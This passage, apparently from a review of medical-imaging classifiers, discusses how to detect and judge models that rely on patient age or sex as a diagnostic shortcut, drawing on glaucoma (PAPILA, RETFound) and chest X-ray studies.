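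That conclusion is reasonable for most of each loss, but a shortcut could still exist alongside a smaller overlap. A planted shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the eye photographs gave an excess of only 0.004, which is below the test's 0.005 limit, so the test would miss it. That limit also comes from datasets much larger than PAPILA, so the real limit for PAPILA is probably higher.

The same procedure could in principle test a face classifier for reliance on hair length. An auditor would pair women and men with similar hair, remove the hair-length direction and retrain. The auditor would need hair-length labels and enough short-haired women and long-haired men to form the pairs.

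### Auditing from scores alone

Sharma proposes two simpler measures for a hospital that buys a model and can see only its scores. One is the rank correlation between the disease score and age among healthy patients. The other is the AUC on all patients minus the AUC on age-matched patients, which shows how much of the model's apparent performance depends on age differences.

The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.30 for the three models on PAPILA, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 on the larger eye collection, where age and glaucoma are only weakly related. The measures also showed a change that overall AUC did not. When Sharma trained part of RETFound further on PAPILA, its AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and the drop on age-matched eyes grew from 0.04 to about 0.10.

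These measures can't show whether a model uses age as a shortcut or responds to signs of disease that healthy old eyes may share to a small degree. An eye doctor who didn't know the scores or ages reviewed the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest RETFound scores and the ten with the lowest. The high-scoring group was 15 years older on average, but the hollow in the optic disc, which glaucoma enlarges, was about the same size in both groups. This fits a shortcut based on age, but the high-scoring photographs were also of poorer quality, and the model may have responded partly to that.

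### Why removing sex made no difference in OSCAR's models

Achara and colleagues also found the direction that a probe used to identify sex and deleted it from their models' features, which barely changed the predictions. They suggest that the models' reliance on sex is spread over many features rather than confined to a single direction.

The two studies deleted different directions, which probably explains much of the contrast. A probe gives most weight to the features that indicate sex most cleanly and may give little to noisier ones. Suppose men and women differ by one unit on each of two features, and the second is three times as noisy. The best probe weights them 9 to 1. Deleting its direction leaves a difference of 0.88 on the second feature, so a disease classifier that uses that feature will behave almost as before. Sharma deleted the difference between the group averages, which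 in this example would remove the full one-unit difference from both features. After that deletion, linear probes could no longer predict age or sex better than chance, although a small neural network could often still predict age.

The two studies also used different kinds of test images. Sharma measured the loss on patients whose age helped to predict the disease, so removing age information was bound to increase the loss if the model had used it. Achara and colleagues used balanced test images, where sex did not help prediction. Deleting a sex shortcut should therefore have improved the biased CelebA model, which was performing badly on its worst group. Its predictions hardly changed, so the deletion most likely missed the shortcut, and the result is not evidence that the model had none.

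### When using age or sex is legitimate

Sharma's broad definition of a shortcut covers any benefit a model gets because age or sex predicts the disease in the data, even when a doctor would accept that use of age or sex. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and Brown and colleagues warn that ignoring such facts can make a model perform worse. They also point out that relying on these facts can harm unusual patients, such as men with breast cancer.

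A reasonable condition is that the association also holds where people will use the model. In PAPILA, about 6% to 7% of eyes from people under 60 had glaucoma, compared with 42% to 47% from people aged 70 or over, so the odds were about 12 times as high in the older group. If the true rates in a screening programme were 2% and 6%, the odds would be only about three times as high, and a model that had learned PAPILA's ratio would wrongly flag far too many healthy older people.

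A model can give too much weight even to a correct association. Brown and colleagues describe models that favour a patient's age over more direct evidence of disease, which amounts to stereotyping. They treat race differently because they regard it as a social category, and they consider any use of such an attribute likely to be a shortcut.

Developers can also check whether the attribute improves diagnosis. In Brown and colleagues' effusion experiments, models trained on balanced ages had an average AUC of 0.883, almost the same as the 0.882 for models trained on the original data, and they were fairer. The comparison is approximate because the test images for each figure had a different mix of ages. The AUC was higher on the biased data, 0.901, but only because age predicted effusion more strongly in those patients. That advantage would shrink in a hospital with a different mix of patients.
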